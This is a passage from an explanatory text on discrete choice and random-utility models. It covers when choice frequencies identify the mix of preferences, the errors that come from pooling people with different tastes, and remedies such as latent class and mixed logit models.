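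q(x, A) = Σ (−1)^(|B| − |A|) P(x, B)

where the sum runs over every choice set B that contains all of A, and |A| is the number of options in A.

For example, suppose the analyst wants the share of people who rank the bus third, ahead of only the bicycle. She starts with the share who choose the bus when only the bus and the bicycle are available. Some of these people prefer the bus to the car or the train, so she subtracts the share who still choose it when the car is added and the share who still choose it when the train is added. People who rank the bus first have now been subtracted twice, so she adds their share back once. In both of Fishburn's towns this gives 50 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 50 per cent. Falmagne also proved that a full table of choice frequencies fits some random-utility model if and only if none of the q's is negative, which extended Block and Marschak's conditions to any number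 of options.

So for each option, the analyst learns how many people rank any given group of rivals above it, but not how those people order the group or the options below. This is enough for many practical questions. Observationally equivalent mixes by definition predict the same frequencies in the choice sets already covered, so a forecaster who cares only about those frequencies can use any such mix. The frequencies also determine the share of people who rank the bus third and what drivers will do if only cars disappear (in both towns they take the train). But they don't determine what the drivers will do if cars and trains disappear together.

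Some questions about welfare also have definite answers. *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* (Sher, Fox and colleagues, 2011) considers people who compare whole choice sets. Suppose a city plans to replace its bus with a train, and everyone can still drive. A resident gains if she would choose the train when the car, the train and the bus are all available, loses if she would choose the bus, and doesn't care if she would choose the car. If the shares from that larger set are 50 per cent car, 30 per cent train and 20 per cent bus, the plan would win a vote by 30 to 20. The paper shows that the frequencies also determine how people rank any three plans, but may not with four. To apply the result, the analyst needs frequencies from a choice set that combines the plans, which a city that runs only one plan at a time won't have. The result also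 gives the number of winners and losers, but not how much each of them gains or loses.

### Every equivalent population is a few swaps away

Fishburn's example has a simple structure, which a table of the two tastes makes visible:

| | Bus over bicycle | Bicycle over bus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car over train | s | 50 − s | 50 |
| Train over car | 50 − s | s | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

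The choice frequencies determine the totals, but they are consistent with any value of s from 0 to 50. The speed town has s = 50 and the privacy town has s = 0. A town with s = 25, in which a quarter of the residents hold each ranking, would produce the same choice frequencies.

Caradonna and Turansick (2024), in *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model*, show that this is, in a sense, the only way the mix can be ambiguous. Suppose two rankings have the same options in their top k places but order those options differently, and also order the remaining options differently. Cutting both rankings below place k and exchanging the lower parts produces a new pair. For each option, the groups of rivals ranked above it are the same in both pairs, so by Falmagne's theorem, moving equal shares of people from the two old rankings to the two new ones doesn't change any choice frequency.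 Caradonna and Turansick call this a Ryser swap, after a mathematician who studied tables of zeros and ones with fixed row and column totals. They prove that a finite sequence of such swaps connects any two observationally equivalent distributions.

Turning one population into another with the same choice frequencies may take more than one swap. In their example with six options, one population is split equally between abcdef, baefcd and cdbafe, and the other between abefcd, bacdfe and cdbaef. Exchanging the last four places of abcdef and baefcd gives abefcd and bacdef. Neither population contains bacdef, but it has the same top four options as cdbafe, in a different order. Exchanging the last two places of these two rankings gives bacdfe and cdbaef, which completes the second population.

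The detour matters when an analyst allows people to hold only some rankings. If she allows all of them, she can use Turansick's earlier, simpler test, by which the mix is unique exactly when no swap is possible between any two of its rankings. If she allows only the six rankings in the example, the mix is not unique, because two swaps in a row lead back to rankings she allows. She might miss this if she checked only one swap at a time, since each leads to a ranking she has excluded.

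### How many rankings can a model allow?

One way to make the mix unique is to exclude some rankings in advance. Chambers and Turansick (2024), in *The Limits of Identification in Discrete Choice*, calculate how many must go. With n options there are n! possible rankings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and a list of rankings can be identified only if it contains at most

(n − 2) × 2^(n−1) + 2

of them.

| Options | Possible rankings | Most that an identified list can contain | Proportion |
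|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| 4 | 24 | 18 | 75% |
| 5 | 120 | 50 | 42% |
| 6 | 720 | 130 | 18% |
| 7 | 5,040 | 322 | 6% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 1,794 | 0.5% |

The proof represents each ranking as a column of ones and zeros that records what a person with that ranking chooses from every choice set. The population's choice frequencies are the average of these columns, weighted by the share of people who hold each ranking. The weights are unique exactly when the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others. In Fishburn's example, the columns for abcd and badc have the same sum as those for abdc and bacd, so the columns are not independent.

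With four options, each of the six pairs gives one independent share, because the two shares in a pair must add up to 100 per cent. Each of the four sets of three gives two, and the full set gives three, for a total of 17. The weights must also add up to one, which makes 18 equations, and these can determine at most 18 unknowns.

To show that some list reaches the limit, Chambers and Turansick represent each ranking as a route on a diagram. The diagram has one point for each of the 16 sets of options, including the empty set. Starting from the full set, a person removes her favourite option, then her next favourite, and so on until nothing is left. The diagram has 32 arrows for the possible steps, and one more arrow from the empty set back to the full set turns each ranking into a loop. By a standard result in graph theory, the number of independent loops equals the number of arrows minus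 the number of points plus one, or 33 − 16 + 1 = 18. Every loop consists of one or more rankings joined end to end, so 18 independent rankings must exist.

A list can be short and still not be identified, as with Fishburn's four rankings, which are far below the limit of 18. But the list abcd, bcda, cdab and dabc is identified, because each ranking has a different favourite, so one survey of the full choice set reveals their shares. (With three options, this pattern produced the circular majorities of the last section.) Chambers and Turansick offer a more general check, in which one finds a ranking that is the only one on the list to contribute to some q(x, A), reads off its share, removes it from the list and repeats. If this process empties the list, the list is identified. The converse fails, since they also construct an identified list of eight rankings on which the process can't start.

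The limit applies to models that exclude some rankings. The logit model allows all 24 rankings of four options, but it is still identified because it imposes a different kind of strong restriction, in which three differences in utility determine all 24 shares.

### Which restrictions make the mix unique?

The most natural way to exclude rankings is to suppose that people differ along a single dimension. If commuters differ only in how much they will pay for speed, the analyst can order the options from fastest to slowest and the commuters from thriftiest to most impatient. As she moves towards the most impatient, each pair of options changes places at most once, always in favour of the faster one. Economists call such preferences single-crossing, and Apesteguia, Ballester and Lu proved in 2017 that they make the mix unique. If 30 per cent prefer the bus to the bicycle, for example, they must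 be the most impatient 30 per cent. Each pairwise share therefore marks a point on the line of commuters, and together the points determine everybody's ranking. The random parameter model of the last section, in which risk aversion varied and noise did not, applies the same idea to gambles.

Single-crossing is a severe restriction. According to Chambers and Turansick, at most n(n − 1)/2 + 1 rankings can satisfy it together, which is 7 of the 24 possible rankings of four options and 37 of the 362,880 rankings of nine. The mix it recovers also depends on how the analyst orders the options. Ordering them by speed fits the speed town and rules out the privacy town, where the people who prefer the car to the slower train also prefer the bicycle to the faster bus. Ordering them by privacy leads to the opposite conclusion from the same frequencies, and nothing in the data shows which conclusion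 is right.

Sher and colleagues report that assuming only that people like more of a good thing is not enough to recover the mix of preferences. If everyone prefers a faster, cheaper option to a slower, more expensive one, the analyst can rule out some rankings, but the mix is still ambiguous once there are four options, none of which beats another on every attribute. Two attributes with four levels each are enough for this to happen. For example, a fast, expensive car, a slow, free bicycle and two options between them in speed and price meet the condition.

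Prices that vary widely do help recover the mix of preferences. Sher and colleagues assume that each person values an option at some amount of money and that each dollar she spends on it lowers her utility by the same amount. She then drives if, for every alternative, the extra amount she would pay for it over driving is less than its extra price. Varying several prices at once makes each choice depend on several tastes together, and choices at enough different prices show how those tastes are combined in the population. But prices must range as widely as people's valuations and vary for reasons unrelated to tastes. A later section discusses the second requirement.

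### When the options are gambles

A choice between lotteries can also depend on several tastes at once. In 2006, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved that if everyone maximises expected utility, choices between lotteries determine the mix of utility functions uniquely. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose the worst prize, say $0, has utility 0 and the best, $100, has utility 1. If someone who already holds a lottery is offered one extra percentage point of chance of $50 in exchange for t points of her chance of $100, she accepts if her utility for $50 is above t. The share of people who accept at each t therefore gives the distribution of that utility.

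With two middle prizes, $30 and $60, the analyst can offer a trade that adds a percentage point to the chance of each. The share of people who accept depends on the sum of their utilities for the two prizes, and other trades give other weighted sums. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, the distributions of all such sums together determine the joint distribution of the two utilities, so the analyst learns how often a high utility for $30 goes with a high utility for $60. None of the choice sets in Fishburn's example could show how often the two tastes there go together.

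But many people don't maximise expected utility. In the Allais paradox, people prefer a sure million to a gamble that offers a chance of a larger prize but adds a small risk of getting nothing, yet they choose the gamble with the larger prize when both options are unlikely to pay anything. Lin therefore asks whether choice frequencies still determine a unique mix of preferences under theories that allow such reversals.

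- Disappointment aversion adds one number to expected utility, for how strongly a person reacts to outcomes below the value she puts on the whole lottery. Lin proves that the mix remains unique.
- Weighted expected utility lets some prizes count for more than their probabilities. The mix is unique with three possible prizes but not with four or more.
- Betweenness preferences, a broader class that includes both of these theories, can leave the mix ambiguous with only three prizes.

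Lin's counterexample for betweenness preferences is a geometric version of Fishburn's swap. With three prizes, each lottery is a point in a triangle, and a person's indifference curves (lines that join lotteries she likes equally) are straight. Under expected utility they are also parallel, so her choices in one corner of the triangle determine her choices elsewhere. Betweenness preferences allow the lines to have different slopes. Lin takes two people who share the indifference line through the middle prize and swaps their maps below that line. The two new people produce the same choice frequencies as the original pair. Weighted expected utility rules out this swap because it requires all of a person's lines to meet at one point when extended, and the new maps would have two such points. But with four prizes, Lin finds another way to change the mix of preferences without changing the frequencies.

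An earlier result established uniqueness for a theory with infinitely many parameters, so, as Lin points out, having few parameters can't be what makes a theory identified. It is an open question what separates identified theories from the rest. A researcher who fits a mix of weighted-utility types to gambles with four prizes should expect the estimated mix to depend partly on the shape she assumed for it.

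Some assumptions give a unique answer that no choice frequencies could contradict. In a 2024 result cited by Lin, Suleymanov assumes, roughly, that how people order the options above any cut in their rankings is independent of how they order those below it. If a set of frequencies fits a random-utility model, exactly one mix with this property produces it. For Fishburn's two towns, that mix puts a quarter of residents in each of the four rankings, which is not the actual mix in either town.

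### Types instead of rankings

Often an analyst needs only the sizes of a few recognisable groups, or types, rather than the share of people with each ranking. Kops, Manzini and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *Identifying Behavioral Types*, using data from just one choice set. The analyst knows which options each type might choose. They show that the shares of the types are identified for almost all values of the types' choice probabilities if and only if one can match every type with a different option that it might choose.

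Suppose a canteen serves lentils, fish and steak. Vegans choose only lentils, pescatarians choose lentils or fish, and everyone else may choose any dish. Matching vegans with lentils, pescatarians with fish and unrestricted eaters with steak satisfies the condition. If 35 per cent of customers choose steak, and unrestricted eaters choose it half of the time, then unrestricted eaters are 70 per cent of customers. If they choose fish 30 per cent of the time, they account for 21 percentage points of fish's share. If that share is 33 per cent, the other 12 points come from pescatarians. If pescatarians choose fish 60 per cent of the time, they are 20 per cent of customers, which leaves 10 per cent vegan. A fourth type of customer would have no dish left to match with, and the calculation would no longer have a unique answer.

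The matching condition guarantees a unique mix for given choice probabilities, but the analyst still needs to know those probabilities. If pescatarians actually choose fish 80 per cent of the time, the same sales imply that they make up only 15 per cent of customers and vegans another 15 per cent. Kops and colleagues give conditions under which choices on several occasions identify both the mix and the probabilities.

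### Following the same people

The analyst can resolve Fishburn's ambiguity by linking two choices made by the same person. She asks each resident to choose between the car and the train, and then between the bus and the bicycle. Everyone who picks the car also picks the bus in the speed town, but nobody does in the privacy town. More generally, Sher and colleagues note that a person's choices from every pair of options reveal their whole ranking, which takes six choices with four options and 36 with nine. A survey that asks people to rank all the options reveals the same ranking in one question. Mixed logit, which the next section introduces, often relies on repeated choices too, but it needs fewer of them because it assumes a shape for the distribution of tastes.

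Linking a person's choices works only if she keeps the same ranking from one choice to the next. She might instead draw a new ranking each morning, either from the two in the speed town or from the two in the privacy town. Her choices on different mornings are then independent, so the probability that she picks the car one day and the bus another is the same for either pair. An analyst could follow her for years without finding out which pair she draws from. With panel data, an analyst can therefore recover the mix of rankings when it comes from stable differences between people, but not when it comes from fluctuations within one person.

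### Bounds when the mix stays ambiguous

If the analyst can't follow people and doesn't trust any restriction, she can still calculate a range for the quantity she wants to know. Sher and colleagues treat the share of each ranking as an unknown and find the largest and smallest values of that quantity consistent with the observed frequencies. This is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve routinely, although the number of unknowns grows with the number of rankings.

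Choice frequencies leave a narrower range of possible mixes when most people agree on each comparison. In Fishburn's towns, the share of residents who prefer both the car to the train and the bus to the bicycle could be anywhere from 0 to 50 per cent. If instead 90 per cent preferred the car to the train and 80 per cent preferred the bus to the bicycle, the share with both preferences would have to be between 70 and 80 per cent.

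The same method gives ranges for choice sets that nobody has observed. When 60 per cent of residents travel by car, 30 per cent by bus and 10 per cent by bicycle, these shares alone imply that between 30 and 90 per cent would take the bus if there were no cars, because any number of the drivers could switch to it. The logit model's assumptions narrow this range to a single figure, 75 per cent.

Scheid, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling*, extend this approach to populations in which each person follows her own logit model and the utilities can vary in any way. In one example, a streaming service wants to know how many people would watch a title if the service added certain others to its catalogue. They derive confidence intervals for the ends of the range, to allow for sampling error. They also warn against the common shortcut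 of replacing the continuous variety of tastes with a finite grid, which may leave out the populations at the extremes and so make the range look narrower than the data justify.

All these calculations assume that people who face different choice sets have the same mix of preferences, but people who like trains tend to live near stations. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) drops the assumption and derives the tightest possible bounds, which the analyst can calculate by adding up observed frequencies. Suppose 10 per cent of residents live near a station and can choose between train, car and bus, and 80 per cent of them take the train. The other 90 per cent have only the car and the bus. If everyone had a station, the train's share could be anywhere from 8 to 98 per cent, because the analyst cannot tell from choices between car and bus how many of those people would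 take the train.

The effect of taking the train away from everyone is much easier to predict. If 70 per cent of the residents without a station drive, those drivers make up 63 per cent of the town. Among residents near the station, the 15 per cent who drive now would still drive, which adds 1.5 points. The 5 per cent who take the bus would still take it. Only the train riders, 8 per cent of the town, would have to switch to either the car or the bus, so the car's share would lie between 64.5 and 72.5 per cent.

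## What goes wrong when everyone is assumed to have the same utilities?

Many analysts pool everyone's choices, fit one logit model and treat the result as the utilities of a typical person, without trying to recover the mix of preferences. This requires the homogeneity assumption, which fails in the town of loyalists. When tastes differ, the pooled utilities can rank two options in the opposite order from the average preference, and predictions based on them can be badly wrong when an option is added or removed.

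### When the pooled utility has the wrong sign

Suppose a canteen serves two soups, A with peanuts and B without. For 70 per cent of customers, A's systematic utility is 2 higher than B's. Peanuts make the other 30 per cent ill, and for them A's systematic utility is 6 lower than B's. Every customer follows the logit model exactly.

| Customers | Share of customers | Utility gap, A minus B | Choose A |
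|---|---|---|---|
| Like peanuts | 70% | +2 | 88.1% |
| Fall ill | 30% | −6 | 0.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | −0.4 (average) | 61.7% |

Suppose 70 per cent of customers prefer soup A to soup B by 2 units of utility, and the other 30 per cent prefer B by 6. The average utility gap is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 6 = −0.4, which favours B. In a logit model, A still takes 61.7 per cent of sales. An analyst who assumes that all customers have the same utilities will therefore calculate a gap of ln(61.7/38.3), or +0.48, and conclude that the typical customer slightly prefers A.

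Pooling the groups causes this error because the logit curve is steep near 50 per cent and almost flat near 0 and 100. If the second group's gap were −2, they would choose A 12 per cent of the time, A's total share would be 65 per cent, and the average gap would be +0.8. Tripling their dislike to −6 lowers the average gap by 1.2 but A's share by less than four points, because they rarely chose A anyway. Even if their gap were −100, A's share would still be 62 per cent. The noise here is exactly what the logit model assumes, so the error comes entirely from pooling, unlike in section 2, where the cyclist's skewed noise misled the analyst.

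The average of −0.4 assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both groups. The logit model measures each person's gap relative to the spread of her own ε. Suppose the people who fall ill read every label, so that their choices contain only a third as much noise as the other group's. Their −6 would then be worth −2 in the other group's units, and the average gap would be +0.8. Even if the noise were equal, someone would have to judge that equal gaps matter equally. Converting the gaps into dollars doesn't remove the problem, because a dollar may matter more to a poor customer than to a rich one. Choice frequencies can't determine how to compare the two groups' gaps. The pooled +0.48 doesn't avoid the problem either, since it would match a meaningful average only by coincidence. Developers who fit an AI system's rewards to pooled human comparisons face the same difficulty, which a later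 section discusses.

Pooling people with different utilities also distorts the estimated attribute weights. Hancock and Buckell (2025), in *A generalised discrete mixture model to better capture preference heterogeneity*, simulated ten patients who differed in how much they cared about the price and quality of drugs, with 50 choices each. A single logit model gave a weight of about −0.45 to price and 0.9 to quality, which was closer to the weights of the less sensitive patients than to the average. The less sensitive patients choose more randomly, so large weights would give many of their choices a probability near zero. Maximum likelihood penalises this heavily, which keeps the estimated weights small.

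### Adding a second bus

Suppose half of a town's commuters prefer the car to the red bus by 4 units of utility, and the other half prefer the red bus by the same amount. The town splits evenly between the two, so a homogeneous logit model assigns the car and the red bus equal utilities. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The model assigns all three options the same utility, so it predicts that the car's share will fall to a third.

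| | Car's share before | Car's share after |
|---|---|---|
| Commuters who prefer the car | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Commuters who prefer the bus | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Whole town | 50% | 48.7% |
| Homogeneous logit prediction | 50% | 33.3% |

The car keeps about 49 per cent of commuters after the blue bus is introduced. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the ratio of car drivers to red-bus riders would stay at 1 to 1, but it rises to 1.9 to 1. The blue bus takes nearly all its passengers from the red one, because the people who like buses were already riding it. Each commuter's own choice probabilities still satisfy this condition, but the town's shares don't, because the new option draws much more on people who like buses than on the rest.

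The prediction of 48.7 per cent is still slightly too low if nobody cares about colour, since the car should then keep its 50 per cent share. The logit model gives the blue bus its own draw of ε, so it predicts that a few drivers will switch to it. The error is small here because the utility gaps of 4 are large compared with the noise. With gaps of 1, the car's predicted share would fall to 37 per cent. Allowing for different tastes corrects the forecast only to the extent that stable tastes, rather than fresh draws of ε, explain who takes the bus.

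Keane and Wasi (2016) give a commercial example in *How to Model Consumer Heterogeneity*. If Toyota launches a small economy car, it should compete mainly with other small cars, but a homogeneous logit model predicts that it will take the same proportion of sales from luxury cars as from other small cars. Regulators reviewing a merger need to know where customers would switch, because two firms whose customers readily switch between them may raise prices after merging. Switching patterns aren't always obvious. In Keane and Wasi's data on frozen pizza, when one variety became more expensive, most of its lost sales went to other brands rather than to other varieties of the same brand.

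### Recording who the people are

The simplest remedy is to use what the analyst knows about each person. If the canteen records which customers react to peanuts, it can fit a separate logit model to each group. The shares of 88.1 and 0.2 per cent then give the correct utility gaps of +2 and −6. When there are too many groups to model separately, the analyst can let the weights depend on recorded characteristics, for example by making the weight on cost smaller for people with higher incomes.

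People's recorded characteristics often explain little of the variation in their tastes. Hancock and Buckell reanalysed a survey in which 2,031 American smokers each made 12 choices between two cigarettes, two e-cigarettes and neither. One measure of a model's fit is the average probability (a geometric mean) it gives to the options the smokers chose. Guessing at random among the five options would score 20 per cent, and a logit model with the same utilities for everyone scored 21.7 per cent. Adding 15 characteristics, including age, ethnicity, education and whether the smoker also vaped, required 75 more parameters and raised the score only to 23.3 per cent.

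### Latent classes

If the canteen has no record of who falls ill, it may still find out from repeated purchases. In a latent class model, the population consists of a few groups, each with its own utilities, and the analyst estimates the utilities and the size of each group without knowing who belongs to which. The probability of a person's whole series of choices is

P(series) = Σₘ πₘ × Pₘ(choice 1) × Pₘ(choice 2) × …

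where πₘ is the share of people in class m and Pₘ is the logit probability for that class. Multiplying the probabilities before adding up the classes keeps each person in the same class throughout.

Suppose every customer buys soup ten times. If they all chose A with probability 0.617 each time, about one in 15,000 would never choose it. With the two groups above, 29 per cent would never choose it. Each customer's repeated choices therefore help distinguish the two cases, even though A's pooled share is the same in both.

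The analyst can then work out which class a person probably belongs to. A customer who buys B once has a 78 per cent chance of belonging to the class that falls ill. If she buys B three times in a row, the chance is 99.6 per cent. Hancock and Buckell complain that researchers often skip this calculation and label the classes as if each person belonged to one for certain.

Another objection to latent classes is that they tie tastes together. A model might have one class that cares about price but not quality and another that cares about quality but not price, which leaves no place for someone who cares about both. A discrete mixture, an older model, instead sorts people separately for each attribute. With two possible weights on each of six attributes, it allows 2⁶ = 64 combinations. A plain discrete mixture treats the tastes as unrelated, but a newer, generalised version can make some combinations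 more common than others.

| Model of the smokers' choices | Estimated parameters | Average probability of the recorded choice |
|---|---|---|
| One logit model for everyone | 12 | 21.7% |
| The same, with 15 characteristics | 87 | 23.3% |
| Two latent classes | 18 | 25.5% |
| Discrete mixture | 22 | 29.5% |
| Generalised discrete mixture | 24 | 30.5% |
| The same, with 15 characteristics | 99 | 30.8% |

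Two latent classes improved the fit more than all 15 characteristics did, with far fewer parameters. This is partly because a latent class model can use a smoker's early choices to predict her later ones, which the single logit model cannot do. Adding the characteristics to the best model improves its fit so little that the version without them scores best on the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters.

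In a second survey, of 2,000 smokers with little or no interest in quitting, the criterion (lower is better) fell from 31,217 for a single logit model to 21,737 for three latent classes and 21,224 for a generalised discrete mixture. Hancock and Buckell now doubt an earlier analysis that divided these smokers into "switchers" and "non-switchers", because the smokers' preferences look much more varied. However, two latent classes fitted better than a plain discrete mixture when they simulated people who each cared about only cost or only quality. They left the comparison with mixed logit for later work.

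### Mixed logit

Tastes need not fall into a few groups. In a mixed logit model, the weights β vary continuously over the population with a distribution f, and the share of people who choose option i is

Pᵢ = ∫ [exp(βxᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ)] f(β) dβ

Mixed logit averages the ordinary logit formula over f, the distribution of weights across people. The integral usually has no closed-form solution, so a computer draws several hundred sets of weights from f, calculates the logit probabilities for each set and averages them. It then adjusts the mean and spread of f until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If f puts all its probability on a few points, the model is a latent class model.

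Most analysts assume that f is a normal distribution, which can give some people weights with an implausible sign. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models*, fitted several models to a Danish survey of 2,197 people who chose between routes that differed in time and cost. With independent normal distributions, the estimated weight on time had a mean of −0.109 and a standard deviation of 0.286. Taken literally, this means that 35 per cent of travellers prefer a longer journey. A lognormal distribution, which gives every weight the same sign, fitted the data better with the same number of parameters.

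### What the approximation theorem promises

Mixed logit owes much of its popularity to a proof in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) that, for almost any random-utility model, there is a mixed logit model whose choice probabilities are as close as one likes to those of the original. The main conditions are that utility changes continuously with the attributes, that the attributes stay within a bounded range and that ties have zero probability.

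The proof first approximates each person's utility with a polynomial in the recorded attributes (their squares, products and higher powers). The polynomial's coefficients depend on the person's unrecorded tastes. The proof then adds independent extreme-value noise so small that it hardly ever changes which option comes first. Dividing the utilities, including the noise, by the size of that noise gives a logit model with very large weights, and averaging over people's tastes turns it into a mixed logit model.

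McFadden and Train point out that the theorem doesn't specify which distribution of weights to use or how many polynomial terms to include. They also warn that the data may not identify the approximating model, or that its estimates may grow without limit. Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, add that practitioners widely misread the result as covering mixed logit with normally distributed weights. In the theorem, the analyst can choose any distribution, and a normal one will often be wrong.

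The polynomial terms matter too. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) considers a fixed list of options and all the choice sets drawn from it. It shows that a mixed logit model can approximate every random-utility model on these choice sets if and only if no option's attributes are a weighted average of the other options' attributes, where the weights add up to one and may be negative. With n options, this requires at least n − 1 attributes, and n − 1 are almost always enough.

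Suppose a train, a bus and a bicycle differ only in speed, with the bus in the middle. Anyone who likes speed ranks the train first and anyone who dislikes it ranks the bicycle first, so no weight on speed can put the bus first. A constant for the bus raises or lowers it for everyone, so it can't make half the town rank the bus first and the other half rank it last. Adding the square of speed as a second attribute solves the problem, because some people can then prefer a medium speed.

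The paper demonstrates the practical problem with sales data for four DVDs, each described by its price and number of helpful reviews. A mixed logit model that uses only these two attributes cannot produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. Without constants for the options, the model cannot predict that more than 11.1 per cent of customers will switch from product 2 to product 4 when product 2 is no longer available, whatever the distribution of tastes.

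In a hypothetical shop, a quarter of customers would buy nothing (product 4) if they couldn't have product 2. Another quarter want product 1 but would happily take product 3, the most profitable one. A manager with limited shelf space should therefore drop product 1, but the model may lead her to drop product 2 and lose a quarter of her customers. Adding squares and interactions of the two attributes to the model removes the approximation error, but makes the estimates less precise in small samples.

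Different mixes of preferences can produce identical choice frequencies, so a model that closely approximates the frequencies may still not recover people's tastes. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (Allen and Rehbeck, 2020) shows how to identify the mean, the variance and the other moments of the weights without assuming the shape of their distribution. Earlier results required either an attribute that varies without limit or a known distribution for ε, and this one requires neither. It does assume that people's weights are independent of ε and that some attributes affect the utility of only one option.

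### Different tastes or different noise?

As section 2 showed, if a commuter's estimated weights on time and cost are both twice someone else's, she may care twice as much about both or have half as much noise in her choices. For the same reason, an analyst can't average the soup customers' utilities without a further assumption.

Fiebig and colleagues argued that much of what researchers call taste variation is variation in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others. Their generalised multinomial logit model gives each person her own weights and multiplies them all by a personal factor, the inverse of her scale. They fitted it to ten surveys about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. In all ten, a model with the personal factor did better than mixed logit with normally distributed weights on two measures of fit that penalise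 extra parameters. In three of them, only the factor varied between people in the best model. The improvement came from better describing people at the extremes, such as those who nearly always decide on one attribute and those who choose almost at random.

Hess and Rose accept that some people's choices are noisier than others', but deny that these models can measure the difference. A logit model estimates only the product of the personal factor and the weight. Multiplying a normally distributed weight by a random personal factor produces a distribution with longer tails, and the model may fit better simply because that shape matches the data better.

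They tested this with the Danish survey. Multiplying one lognormal variable by another gives a third lognormal variable, so a separate random factor adds no flexibility to a model that already has correlated lognormal weights. If the factor captured something distinct, adding it should still improve the fit. The table gives the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to all 17,020 choices. Values closer to zero are better, and guessing would give −11,797.

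| Time and cost weights | Without a random factor | With a random factor |
|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,379 | −10,257 |
| Normal, independent | −9,664 | −9,367 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654 | −9,347 |
| Lognormal, independent | −9,463 | −9,326 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,327 | −9,324 |

The factor improved the fit by 307 points with correlated normal weights, but by less than 3 with correlated lognormal weights, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error. It improved the independent lognormal model because the time and cost weights shared it, which made them correlated. A model that directly allowed this correlation fitted just as well.

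Hess and Rose have the better argument about what the data can identify. The ten surveys remain good evidence that normal distributions describe people's weights badly, but they don't show how much of the variation comes from noise. In their 2016 paper, Keane and Wasi, who had helped to develop the generalised model, accepted that it can be treated as just another distribution of weights. They also found that it worked best for survey answers, while a mixture of several normal distributions worked better for actual purchases. The distribution of tastes inferred from a survey may therefore differ from the one in the market. To separate noise from taste, the analyst needs outside information, such as a measure of how carefully each person answered the survey.

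The choice of model can also affect estimated willingness to pay. In the Danish data, the estimated value of time was 38 kroner an hour with the same weights for everyone, and 9 kroner when Hess and Rose added only the random factor. The unit of utility cancels out of both figures. But travellers probably differ in how they trade time against money, and different travellers have more influence over the estimate in each model.

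### Stable tastes or the effect of past choices?

All the remedies so far assume that a person's tastes stay the same from one choice to the next. If commuters who took the bus yesterday are more likely to take it today, a latent class or mixed logit model will attribute this to stable differences in taste. The economist James Heckman distinguished this explanation from state dependence, in which the past choice affects the next one. For example, a commuter who has ridden the bus once may have learned the timetable or bought a pass.

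In each of two hypothetical towns, half of commuters take the bus on any given day and 82 per cent repeat yesterday's choice. In the town of fixed tastes, half the commuters take the bus with probability 0.9 every day and the other half with probability 0.1. In the town of habit, everyone is alike and repeats yesterday's choice with probability 0.82. Two days of data can't distinguish the towns, but three can. Among people who drove on Monday and took the bus on Tuesday, 82 per cent will take the bus on Wednesday in the town of habit, where only Tuesday's choice matters. In the town of fixed tastes, only 50 per cent will, because someone who has made each choice once is equally likely to be of either type.

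The difference matters to a city considering closing the roads for a day. In the town where commuters follow habit, 82 per cent would still take the bus the next day and 70 per cent the day after, whereas in the town where tastes are fixed, the share would return to 50 per cent immediately.

Real commuters may have both stable tastes and habits, and the data usually begin long after the habits formed. The first recorded choice then reflects both a person's tastes and her earlier choices. An analyst who treats it as a random starting point will mistake some of the effect of taste for habit. McFadden and Train note that mixed logit also has this "initial values problem". One treatment they describe is a latent class model in which the size of each class depends on the first recorded choice.

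A third possible explanation is something like an injured knee, which can keep someone on the bus for weeks without any stable taste or habit. A temporary price change helps separate habit from the other two explanations. If Monday's fare was cut at random and more people still ride on Tuesday, when the fare is back to normal, neither tastes nor injuries can explain the increase.

### Asking the same question three times in a row

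Random-utility models explain a person's changing choices by changes in her utility. That is plausible when days pass between the choices. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, studied choices made only seconds apart by asking 80 students to choose between pairs of lotteries. In one part of the experiment, the same questions came up several times, separated by others. In another, each question appeared three times in a row, as the students knew it would.

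Ninety per cent of students gave different answers to at least one repeated question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent did when they came in a row. Nearly all the changes occurred in four questions with no obviously better lottery, and the difference in the lotteries' expected utilities did little to explain them. When the experimenters repeated one of these questions with stakes ten times as high, half of a new group of subjects changed their answers.

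The students may have wanted to mix their choices. Only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, so choosing lottery A twice and B once amounted to a two-thirds chance of A and a one-third chance of B. Someone who maximises expected utility with fixed tastes never gains from such a mix, because it can't be better than the lottery she likes more. Yet 29 per cent of the students paid a small fee at least once to have a simulated coin flip determine their lottery. Among those who gave different answers when a question was repeated in a row, 79 per cent said in a questionnaire that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge or diversify.

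If a student chooses A twice and B once because she wants that mix, the ratio describes how she likes to spread her risk. The logit formula would still turn her choices into a utility gap of ln 2, or about 0.69, but she has no fluctuating utilities for it to recover. More repetitions would only measure her preferred mix more precisely.

Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that people's answers change mainly because they mix deliberately, but they acknowledge that this depends on assuming that utility stays fixed during consecutive repetitions. A model in which utility jumps between identical questions a few seconds apart would also fit the changing answers, though with expected utility it couldn't explain why people paid for a coin flip.

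In *Stable Randomization*, Agranov, Healy and Nielsen later gave subjects twenty copies of the same choice at once. A sizeable fraction mixed their choices in every setting, even when one option was plainly better. Hedging can't easily explain that, and most theories of a preference for mixing don't allow it. Adeney's experiment in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed to separate the competing explanations, found that ordinary stochastic choice accounted for most of the mixing and a real preference for mixtures for little.

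## What does it take to control for all relevant attributes?

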